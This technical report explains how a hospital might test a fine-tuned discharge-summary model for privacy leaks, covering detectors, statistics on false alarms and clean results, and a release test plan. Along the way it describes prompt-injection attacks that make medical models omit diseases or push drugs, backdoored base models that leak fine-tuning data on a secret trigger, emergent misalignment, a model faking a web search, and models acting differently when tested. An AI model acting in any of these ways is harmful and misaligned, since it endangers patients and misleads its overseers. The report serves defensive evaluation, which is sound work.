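BERT missed about one in 100 US identifiers and one in four Bengali ones. Llama 70B performed the most evenly, but a quarter of its flags on the US notes were wrong, and it took more than three hours to process 100 notes. Recall differed little between men's and women's names.

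The names themselves may not be the main problem, because the researchers also changed addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. Hellemans and colleagues changed one feature at a time and found that different names did not significantly reduce recall, but a different name format reduced it by up to 19 percentage points. In tests by Zambare and colleagues, more varied training data closed most of the gap. BERT's recall on all five groups rose to at least 98% after training on a mixture of naming traditions, even when the mixture left out the tradition being tested.

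Short names are another weak point. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, a test on British reports of drug side effects, the detector found 94% of longer name tokens but 75% of those with three letters or fewer. Patients with short names, such as Ng, may therefore have less protection.

### Searching the training data

A detector can also compare each output with the training notes. Ronaghi and colleagues merged overlapping 30-token matches into the longest continuous passage. If no single note contained the whole passage, they split it into pieces that each matched a note. This shows when a model has combined text from several visits. An algorithm that searches for many passages at once makes the comparison practical for hundreds of thousands of notes.

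A 30-token search would miss the words about Agnes Thorburn's lithium because they run to fewer than 30 tokens. An eight-token search would catch them, but it would also flag many ordinary phrases. Exact searches miss paraphrases too. When Li and colleagues used looser measures of similarity, they found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation. An exact search also can't find details from a wrong chart that was never in the training data.

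The software can also compare the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models assign to a summary's words, given the same prompt. This works like the membership tests, but with harmless summaries in place of the reference notes, and it doesn't depend on the length of the match.

This comparison misses anything the model copied from its prompt, since both models assign high probability to copied text. It can also fail if the base model was trained on the same text. In one test by Li and colleagues, a medical model reproduced 0.50% of a set of research abstracts and its base model reproduced 0.51%, possibly because the base model was also trained on the abstracts.

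### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can recognise a disclosure that shares no wording with the original note, such as a diagnosis revealed through symptoms or drugs. Ronaghi and colleagues told their judge which diagnosis to look for. In a routine audit nobody knows beforehand what might leak, so the judge needs the current patient's record and must look for statements that don't fit it. It may miss details leaked from another patient's note if they are plausible for the current patient.

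Judges vary in accuracy, as the reviews of Chim and colleagues' detector and the disagreements between judges in the MPIB benchmark showed. Asking a model to check its own work can make detection worse. When Burkin had the language model review the identifiers it had found, it discarded about a quarter of the real ones, which cut recall from 95.7% to 71.1% and raised precision by only 3.3 points. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 multi-step or multi-model arrangements, and none beat a single well-written prompt on a combined measure of recall and precision.

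The software must also distinguish a failed check from a clean result, because a judge may run out of space or return something unreadable. Burkin's tool stops and returns nothing if any of its detectors fails, which prevents an unchecked note from passing as a clean one.

### Reading the model's internal state

The detectors so far examine text, but a classifier can examine the numbers inside the model while it works. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in an internal state by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Hauke and colleagues cite one such classifier, PIShield, which wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean inputs on average and missed 1.4% of injections. It needs new labelled examples for each new family of attacks, and it outputs only a score, with no explanation of what it found.

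They tested a method that turns Gemma-3-27B's internal state into words. At each token of an answer, the state at the chosen layer is a list of 5,376 numbers, and a second model, the verbaliser, writes a short description of that list. Its developers trained it together with a third model that rebuilt the numbers from the description alone, so a description that left out important information would score badly. An LLM judge then read the descriptions and the answer separately, without seeing the original letter or image.

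The attacks were instructions to the model either to leave out diseases or to recommend particular drugs. Some took the form of a hospital style guide, and others used the model's own formatting markers to imitate a system command. The table shows how often the judge detected each attack in 50 discharge letters and 19 medical images.

| Attack | Input | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
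|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diseases, style guide | Letter | 98% | 4% |
| Leave out diseases, false system command | Letter | 90% | 2% |
| Recommend drugs, style guide | Letter | 78% | 24% |
| Recommend drugs, false system command | Letter | 14% | 0% |
| Leave out diseases, style guide | Image | 95% | 21% |
| Leave out diseases, false system command | Image | 79% | 32% |
| Recommend drugs, style guide | Image | 95% | 53% |
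| Recommend drugs, false system command | Image | 79% | 21% |
| No attack | Both | 0–5% | 0–5% |

For one letter, the model left out a kidney cancer and gave a bland reassurance, while the verbaliser's text included "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout". The method did worst on letters with the false system command to recommend drugs. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged 12% of these letters, the same rate as for letters with no attack, though it still detected at least 98% of the attacks that removed diseases.

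The gap between 98% and 4% is partly due to the judge reading the answer without the letter, so it couldn't know that the letter mentioned a cancer. The researchers withheld the letter because the injection might have taken control of the judge too. A hospital could instead give the judge the coded list of diagnoses from the patient's record, which an attacker who plants text in a letter usually can't change. That would be a stronger comparison, but the study doesn't include it.

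The verbaliser's descriptions may also not reveal anything special about the model's internal state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, such descriptions added nothing to what could be inferred from the model's input. The verbaliser may also fill gaps from its own knowledge. It is unlikely to have been inventing attacks, because its alarm rate on clean cases was low. But its descriptions could be repeating traces of the injected text, whether or not the model followed it.

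Some of the results of Hauke and colleagues fit that explanation. For images containing a false command to recommend drugs, the model recommended the main target drug, nifedipine, in 9 of 19 answers, but the judge flagged 15 based on the internal state. At least six of the flagged answers did not recommend nifedipine, though they may have recommended the attack's other drug, aspirin. For the letters, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers, but the judge flagged only seven. An alarm from this method is therefore better evidence that the input contained an injection than that the model followed it, though a hospital would also want to know about injections that failed.

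The researchers also gave the model 20 plainly unsafe medical requests. It refused 14, and for 11 of those the verbaliser's text included a safety concern while the model was still processing the request. None of 20 harmless requests produced this signal. But the signal also appeared for the six unsafe requests that the model answered, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will refuse.

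A hospital would have to repeat these tests on its own model, because the verbaliser was made for the original Gemma and fine-tuning may change the internal states it has to describe. The judge's prompt listed the kinds of attack in the study, so the results don't cover unfamiliar ones, and nobody tried to design an attack that evades the method. The method requires access to the model's internal states, and it takes much more computation than a classifier because it needs a separate description of every token.

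### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of the hospital's 100,000 summaries contain a leak, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No leak | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 8.3% of the alarms are real, so reviewers have to read about 12 flagged summaries for each leak they find. Leaks are so rare that a 1% error rate on harmless summaries produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the specificity would have to be about 99.91%.

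The British test on drug reports had the same problem. The detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary tokens, but the test had 263,272 ordinary tokens and only 179 name tokens, so 45% of its flags were wrong.

Specificity also depends on what the detector counts as one case. The hospital summaries in Bodanki and colleagues' study each contained about 60 separate statements. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of statements, each independently, would raise an alarm on 45% of harmless summaries of that length.

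Combining two detectors can catch more leaks or reduce false alarms, depending on the rule for raising an alarm. If both have the accuracy in the table and their errors are independent, raising an alarm when either one flags a summary catches 99 leaks with about 1,990 false alarms. Requiring both to flag it cuts the false alarms to about ten but catches only 81 leaks. Errors usually overlap, as they did in Burkin's test, so the real gain from either rule will be smaller.

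### Correcting the measured rate

In this example, the detector flags 1.089% of summaries, about 11 times the true leak rate. If $p$ is the true rate, the flagged share is made up of real leaks and false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

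Here that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, the correct rate.

The formula works poorly for rare leaks unless the hospital knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the hospital tests the detector on 1,000 harmless summaries and gets ten false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 0.5%, the formula gives about 660 leaks instead of 100, and at 1.8% it gives a negative number. The same uncertainty hardly matters for common problems. If the detector flags 20% of summaries for third-party information, the corrected rate stays between about 20.6% and 21.8%.

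When leaks are rare, it is better to have people read the alarms. If reviewers read all 1,089, they will find the 90 real leaks without knowing the detector's specificity. But they won't learn how many leaks it missed, because they would find 90 whether the detector had caught 90 of 100 leaks or 90 of 500. To estimate that number, they also have to read a sample of the summaries that raised no alarm.

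A random sample is inefficient, because 1,000 unflagged summaries would include any of the ten missed leaks only about 10% of the time. Reviewers can instead read more of the summaries that scored just below the alarm threshold, and adjust for this when they estimate the total. If they read 500 of the 1,000 closest to the threshold and find four leaks, they can estimate that the 1,000 contain about eight. They still need to sample from the other 97,911, because a type of leak the detector can't recognise may score very low.

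The hospital can measure sensitivity more directly by inserting invented patients' details into copies of real summaries and counting how many the detector flags. It should do this separately for different kinds of names and different types of leak. If the detector catches 99% of leaks for one group and 75% for another, it will report 99 and 75 leaks when each group has 100, and the group with more missed leaks will look safer.

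### Clinicians as detectors

Clinicians who read and sign each summary also act as detectors, and the hospital can measure what share of errors they catch. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports on a trial in a children's emergency department where a language model drafted 58 discharge documents. Doctors edited 48 of them. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few errors, the true rates could be from about 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The reviewers rated none of the errors left in the final documents as seriously consequential.

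Another patient's details could resemble either kind of error. A doctor who has just spoken to Mr Pryce may well notice a false statement that he has taken lithium, but a wrong date for an old operation is as easy to overlook as a wrong abbreviation.

Experience may also matter. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the error and the least experienced left it in, but one error can't establish a pattern. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior doctors judged that summaries drafted by a model and edited by residents contained slightly more invented content, most of it minor, than summaries drafted by physicians and edited in the same way.

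The two physicians who checked the answers for Hauke and colleagues knew they were looking for manipulation but, like the judge, saw only the answers. They did better than the judge on images with drug attacks, flagging on average 87% and 74% of answers, compared with the judge's 53% and 21%. They agreed with each other on 93.6% of 234 answers and with the judge on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78 between the physicians but only 0.36 and 0.26 between each physician and the judge. The researchers attribute the low values to how few answers anyone flagged. But the physicians reached 0.78 on the same answers, so the judge probably missed manipulation that they noticed.

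Most clinicians reading summaries will know the patient but won't be looking for an attack or a leak, so these results don't predict how well they will spot one. The hospital can find out by adding invented patients' details to drafts in a training copy of its records system and asking clinicians to edit and sign the drafts as usual. It then counts how many of the planted details remain in the signed versions. The number of edits is a poor substitute, since a doctor can rewrite half a summary and leave another patient's operation in it.

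## What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose the hospital checks 3,000 summaries, each about a different patient, and finds no leaks. The model may still leak, because a rare leak could easily be absent from a sample of that size. A short calculation gives the highest leak rate that fits the result, but only for kinds of leak the checkers would have recognised. The hospital also has to consider failures that nobody thought to look for.

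### Zero leaks in 3,000 summaries

If each summary independently leaks with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 3,000 summaries finds no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would have found at least one leak more than 95% of the time. A hospital that goes on to produce 200,000 summaries could therefore still have 200 leaks. To lower that limit to ten, it would need to test 60,000 summaries without finding a leak.

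Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the checkers catch only a share $s$ of leaks, the limit rises to about $3/(ns)$. Doctors in the emergency department trial caught 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. If the hospital's checkers caught the same share of leaks, the true leak rate after 3,000 clean summaries could still be as high as 0.37%, or about 740 leaks in 200,000.

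Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If the hospital initially thinks leak rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, then after 3,000 clean summaries, Kaur's formula makes the lower rate about 4.5 times as likely as the higher one. If the two rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the same 3,000 summaries make the lower rate only 1.16 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

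A test aimed at a particular fault can provide much more evidence per attempt than an ordinary prompt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a test exposes a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a system fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%. The test with two similar patients works on the same principle, though a clean result is evidence only about the faults the test targets.

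### Why repeated prompts count for less

The 3/n limit holds only if every summary is an independent trial. If the hospital summarises 100 patients' visits 30 times each, it still has 3,000 summaries, but the 30 summaries of Mr Pryce's visit start from the same transcript and chart. If nothing in that transcript or chart resembles Agnes Thorburn's note, the model may never mention her, however many times the tester asks. Those 30 summaries therefore provide little evidence about what the model would write for a patient whose name is almost the same as hers.

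*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an approximate correction. With $N$ results in total, $m$ results per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between results for the same patient, the number of independent results is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the hospital's 3,000 summaries provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. The upper limit on the leak rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%, or roughly 3,100 leaks in 200,000 summaries.

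More repeats can't make up for having few patients. If results for the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, any number of repeats gives no more information than $1/\rho$ independent results, which is two when the correlation is 0.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar problem when language models graded the same answers ten times. On one benchmark, the ten grades gave as much information as between one and two independent grades, so asking an LLM judge to check a summary ten times is a poor substitute for a second method.

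A clean test can't reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count patients instead of summaries, which gives a limit of about 3% for 100 patients. The same caution applies to the 9,600 failed extraction attempts that Noor and colleagues made on models trained with differential privacy. These attempts used 800 canaries, each tested in 12 training runs, and only 80 of them had 50 copies. Counting each canary once gives a limit of about 3.7% on the extraction rate for secrets with 50 copies. Treating all 9,600 attempts as independent trials would give a limit of 0.03% across all the canaries.

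Repeated prompts are still useful for identifying which patients are at risk. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a model that had no safety instructions on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request five times, 36 requests produced at least one unsafe answer. With 25 answers per request, 57 did, although the share of unsafe answers stayed at about 6%. Testers should therefore add patients to estimate the overall leak rate, and repeat prompts more times to check whether a particular patient's details can ever leak.

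### The limit applies only to similar inputs

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability relative to the tasks people are expected to give it. The 3/n limit also depends on those tasks. If 60 of the hospital's 3,000 summaries were about newborns, the limit for newborns is about 5%, not 0.1%. If none were, the test sets no limit for newborns.

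A clean result may no longer apply if the inputs change after release, for example because the hospital opens a new clinic, changes its note template or connects the product to another records system. It also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to what they see. A model may behave differently on prompts that look like tests, so asking it to summarise realistic consultations provides better evidence than using obviously artificial prompts.

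OpenAI tried to get realistic inputs by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model. They measured 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with what happened after release. A hospital could do the same with recorded consultations.

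Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

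Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the live product, and little of it came from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. A hospital's test can therefore give the wrong rate, even with the right patients, if it runs on a different setup from the one clinicians will use.

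### Forecasting leaks too rare to see

Williams and colleagues note that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. But a model may assign a small probability to an output it never produces during a test, and those probabilities can help predict failures at a larger scale.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce an unwanted output. They found that the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of prompts grew. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then approximately

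$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers fitted the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and used them to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in $10^8$ chance of making the model reveal the date of Agnes's fall, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in $10^6$ chance. A test of those 1,000 prompts would almost certainly come back clean. The exponent drops by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula predicts the same proportional drop with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have an exponent of 4.5, or a chance of about one in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a chance of about one in 2,400.

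Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than only the riskiest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

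A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a hospital could still use such a forecast to spot a risk that a clean test missed. The method needs a specific output whose probability the tester can calculate, so it suits a canary's secret or a known detail from Agnes's note better than leaks in general. It also assumes the test prompts come from the same source as later ones. When the researchers looked for any useful answer instead of one exact sentence, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

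Later work tries to use fewer samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds the kinds of input on which a model fails most often, tests more of those, and then corrects for the oversampling. It estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. The method relies on failures clustering in recognisable kinds of input, as leaks might in prompts about patients with similar names.

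In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 tests. Their prompts came from an artificial mixture of tokens, and the estimates varied widely when they changed the mixture. They warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

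Finding the first examples of a model's rare behaviour also remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to train a second model to produce realistic examples of such behaviour. No earlier training method did better than sampling until some examples appeared and then fine-tuning on them.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure are missing

All these methods need someone to define what counts as a failure. At first, nobody had listed the behaviour behind the worst forecast by Williams and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

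The failures a test does find can indicate how many kinds are still missing. Suppose the hospital finds 40 failures in a random sample of summaries and sorts them by cause, such as a misfiled page or a relative's details in the wrong place. Six of the 40 are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{failures found}} = \frac{6}{40} = 15\%$$

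This is because six of the 40 failures were each the only one of their kind. If the tester had found the 40 in random order, the last would have had a six in 40 chance of being a new kind. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

The 15% is a share of failures, not of summaries. If the 40 failures came from 20,000 summaries, the chance that the next summary contains a new kind of failure is 6 in 20,000, or 0.03%.

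The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same source as future ones. It also depends on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. A tester who treats a wrong drug and a wrong dose as different kinds will have more kinds with only one example, and so a higher estimate. The estimate also leaves out failures that the checkers don't recognise.

Forty failures are also too few for a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that holds whatever the true mix of kinds. With 40 failures, the margin at 95% confidence is about 83 percentage points either way, which rules out almost nothing. Reducing it to five points would take more than 10,000 failures. The actual error will often be much smaller than this worst case, but the hospital should treat the 15% as a sign that its list is incomplete rather than as a measurement.

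Targeted testing makes the estimate unreliable because the tester chooses what to look for next. Suppose one of the six kinds of failure seen only once involved a nickname, and the tester tries more nicknames until 20 more fail. Now five kinds have been seen only once among 60 failures, and the estimate falls to 8%, although the tester has learned nothing about other kinds. If the tester instead moves on after finding one example of each kind, every kind has been seen only once and the estimate is 100%. The hospital should therefore calculate the estimate only from randomly sampled summaries, and list failures found by attackers or targeted tests separately.

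If the test finds no failures, there are none to sort. *STADS* (2018) avoids this problem in ordinary software by counting the different paths that test inputs take through a program. The chance of finding a new path then gives an upper limit on the chance of finding a new fault. Different prompts follow much the same path through a language model's code, so a hospital whose test finds no failures has to use the 3/n limit, which covers only failures its checkers would recognise.

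### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated behaviour

A test of summaries would probably miss emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with showing this, for example by fine-tuning models on insecure code. In the paper's own experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

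*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can cause misalignment in many kinds of model, even with a single LoRA add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible. It also notes that the measured size of the effect changes substantially with the choice of judge, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a badly behaved "persona" the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which blocking one small part of the model's internal state during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Other researchers think the model picks up the intent implied by the data, or that the training process itself is responsible.

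None of these experiments used clinical notes, and the financial data and insecure code were themselves flawed, so the results don't show that ordinary notes would have the same effect. But a hospital that tests only summaries wouldn't find out whether they did. To check, it can ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same broad set of questions, most of them unrelated to medicine, and compare the answers. The set has to be broad because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied from question to question.

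Training data can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in it. When Cloud and colleagues trained one model on number sequences written by another that preferred owls, the first model came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the two models having the same base model. Mitchell and colleagues cite this work as a reason to audit a set of synthetic emails as a whole. A hospital that trains a model on synthetic notes from another model could pick up that model's habits in the same way, and reading the notes wouldn't reveal them.

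### Base models that give up later training data

The base model itself may have been tampered with. Che and colleagues showed that someone who controls the training run can hide a record behind a secret trigger. An attacker who tampers with a base model doesn't need that control. They only have to publish the model and wait for a hospital to download and fine-tune it.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which someone trains a model to repeat prompts from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction, then releases the model. After a hospital fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it repeat the hospital's own prompts. For a model that summarises consultations, those prompts would be the transcripts. The attacker can send the instruction through the product's ordinary interface. Finding victims may be easy, since developers often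 name the base model they used.

In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr altered a model's parameters so that an attacker could reconstruct individual fine-tuning records with guaranteed success. In another 2024 paper with the same main title, the attacker alters the model so that it reacts abnormally to chosen records, which only makes it easier to tell later whether those records were in the fine-tuning data.

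An ordinary extraction test would probably miss a secret instruction, just as it would miss Che and colleagues' trigger. Planting canaries doesn't solve this, because the model may reveal them only in response to the right words. Noor and colleagues' failed attempts are no evidence against such an attack either, because they used ordinary prompts on models with no known tampering.

Differential privacy still limits what a tampered model can reveal, but a loose limit gives little protection. Feng and Tramèr found that attacks on tampered models can come close to the proved limit. At an epsilon of 5, an attacker's chance of success can rise up to 148-fold within that limit. Developers often accept a loose guarantee because known attacks fall far short of it, but that reasoning fails if they can't trust the base model. A hospital should get the base model directly from a developer it trusts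 and check that nobody has altered the files.

### What has gone wrong in practice

Reported incidents show which failures have affected people, including some that a test of the model could not have found. The table compares the 2023 ChatGPT fault with three cases that American health organisations disclosed in 2026. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports the first case, and *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports the second. The third comes from *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *The HIPAA Journal*.

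| Incident | What went wrong | What might have caught or prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | A cache fault showed some users the titles of other people's chats | A session test with many simultaneous and cancelled requests |
| Johns Hopkins, 2026 | A worker uploaded 3,182 patients' data to an unapproved AI tool | Blocking unapproved tools and monitoring uploads |
| Weill Cornell Medicine, 2026 | People entered radiology patients' data into AI tools for research, against its privacy policies | Checks on data leaving the records system |
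| Lake Burien, a Washington State care facility, 2026 | A worker drafted case summaries in a personal ChatGPT account, affecting 12 patients | An approved tool for the same job, and blocking personal accounts |

Testing the model alone would have caught none of the four cases. The ChatGPT fault was in the software around the model, and in the other three, people sent data to a tool they shouldn't have used.

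Even a test of the product can leave out the part that fails. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. But the simulations used made-up responses for tools that change stored data, so they didn't cover the real systems behind those tools or the data those systems keep between requests. A hospital that tested its product this way would miss a fault like ChatGPT's.

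The Lake Burien worker was using ChatGPT for much the same job as the hospital's summary model. In a survey that 葉 cites, 40% of hospital staff said they had noticed colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and 20% admitted using one themselves. Delaying an approved product therefore also puts privacy at risk if staff turn to personal accounts in the meantime.

None of the four cases involved a model reciting a patient's record from its training data, but public reports are a poor guide to how often that happens. An upload leaves a record that an investigator can find, but Weill Cornell still took until 6 September to discover data that people had entered in June. If a model puts Agnes's fall in Mr Pryce's summary, his doctor will probably delete it as an invention, and Agnes will never see it. The hospital would discover the leak only if somebody reported the mistake and searched the training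 data for its source.

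## A release test plan for a hospital summary model

Suppose a hospital has 55,000 past discharge letters, each paired with the notes the doctor wrote it from. It wants to fine-tune a downloaded model on 50,000 of these pairs, then use it to draft 100,000 summaries a year for clinicians to review. The plan below is invented for this example. A real hospital would need different numbers but could work them out the same way.

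### Before training

The hospital has to do some preparation before training, because it can't add a canary to a finished model or find new control patients once it has trained on everyone's letters. It sets aside all 5,000 letters about 3,000 patients as controls, which leaves 50,000 letters about 30,000 patients for training. It splits the letters by patient because doctors copy text from one letter into the next, so a patient with even one letter in the training data can't serve as a control. It keeps mothers and their newborns on the same side of the split for the same reason.

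The developers use 1,000 of the held-out patients to choose training settings. The other 2,000 stay sealed, half for the final tests and half for a second round if the model fails.

Next, the developers remove near-copies until no patient detail appears in the same wording more than five times. They then add 600 canaries to match the repetition left in the real letters: 200 appear once, 200 twice and 200 five times. That adds 1,600 invented letters, or 3.1% of the enlarged training set. Half the canaries have the secret in both the notes and the letter, and the other half have it only in the letter. Another 1,000 invented letters stay out of training as references. The developers may test a random half of the canaries while they work on the model, but the rest stay sealed.

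The hospital also writes down which results will block release and who decides. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, lists safety evaluations "with defined pass/fail thresholds before deployment" as a baseline check for every AI system. The check appears in *Model Lifecycle Management*, a chapter in an April 2026 version of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*.

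### The tests in order

| Test | Question | Design | Cases | Blocks release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: canaries | Does this training store secrets? | Read each secret's probability, then sample 100 continuations | 300 sealed canaries, 1,000 references | Any secret extracted | Privacy officer |
| Model: real letters | Can someone get a patient's details out? | Scan all training letters for unusually probable text, then attack with public facts, appointment details and the letter's opening | 500 highest-scoring patients, 500 random ones, 1,000 sealed controls | Any private fact that guessing can't explain, obtained without the letter's opening | Privacy officer |
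| Model: other behaviour | Did fine-tuning change anything else? | Ask the base and fine-tuned models the same broad questions | 500 questions | A clear rise in harmful answers | Clinical safety officer |
| Product: search | Can a search return the wrong chart? | Query the index directly under different users' logins | 2,000 queries | Any passage the user has no right to see | Security lead |
| Product: sessions | Can one request return another's data? | Send simultaneous and cancelled requests, each with its own marker | 100,000 requests | Any marker in the wrong reply | Security lead |
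| Product: similar patients | Where could another patient's facts come from? | The two-patient test | 100 pairs for each of five locations | Any of patient B's facts, except relevant ones that patient A mentioned | Privacy officer |
| Product: prompt injection | What can hostile text achieve? | A skilled tester develops attacks on one set of invented patients and tries the best on another | 500 attempts per goal, then 50 new patients | Any disclosed record or completed unwanted action, or a serious finding changed for two or more new patients | Security lead and clinical safety officer |
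| Product: relatives | Does the summary repeat irrelevant facts about other people? | Clinicians mark what each summary should leave out | 1,000 consultations | Four or more summaries with such a fact about an identifiable person | Heads of department |
| Product: ordinary use | How often does another patient's information appear? | Trace flagged facts to their source, and read a sample of unflagged summaries | 5,000 visits, one per patient | Any confirmed leak | Medical director |

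The developers can help run the tests, but they don't decide what the results mean for release. The medical director signs the release only if nobody has blocked it.

Tests of the model come before most tests of the product because a failed model test may mean retraining, which would make earlier product results out of date. The security lead can run the search and session tests during training because they don't depend on what the model has learned. OWASP's *AI security testing* counts a search that returns unauthorised text as a failure even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already gone where it shouldn't. OWASP also recommends running injection tests with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as the live product.

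In the extraction tests, the privacy officer starts with simple prompts and moves on to harder attacks. The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends this order in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) and gives a similar example. A hospital fine-tunes a model on pseudonymised medical reports, and simple queries then extract personal data from the public text used in pretraining. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can keep testing to find out whether they are. The difference matters because confidential records need stronger protection than public web pages.

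### Setting thresholds

A single pass mark, such as "no more than 0.1% of summaries may leak", treats a stranger's HIV diagnosis and the date of a stranger's knee operation as equally serious. It also ignores how many summaries the hospital will produce. The plan instead starts with the most events of each kind the hospital would accept in a year. If it produces $V$ summaries a year, accepts at most $L$ events, and its checkers catch a share $s$ of them, the 3/n rule gives the number of clean summaries it needs:

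$$n = \frac{3V}{sL}$$

With 100,000 summaries a year and checkers who catch 90% of events, the numbers are as follows.

| Event | Most accepted in a year | Clean summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Another named patient's HIV, abortion or psychiatric history | 1 | 333,000 |
| Another patient's less sensitive details | 20 | 16,700 |
| An irrelevant private fact about an identifiable relative | 1,000 | 333 |

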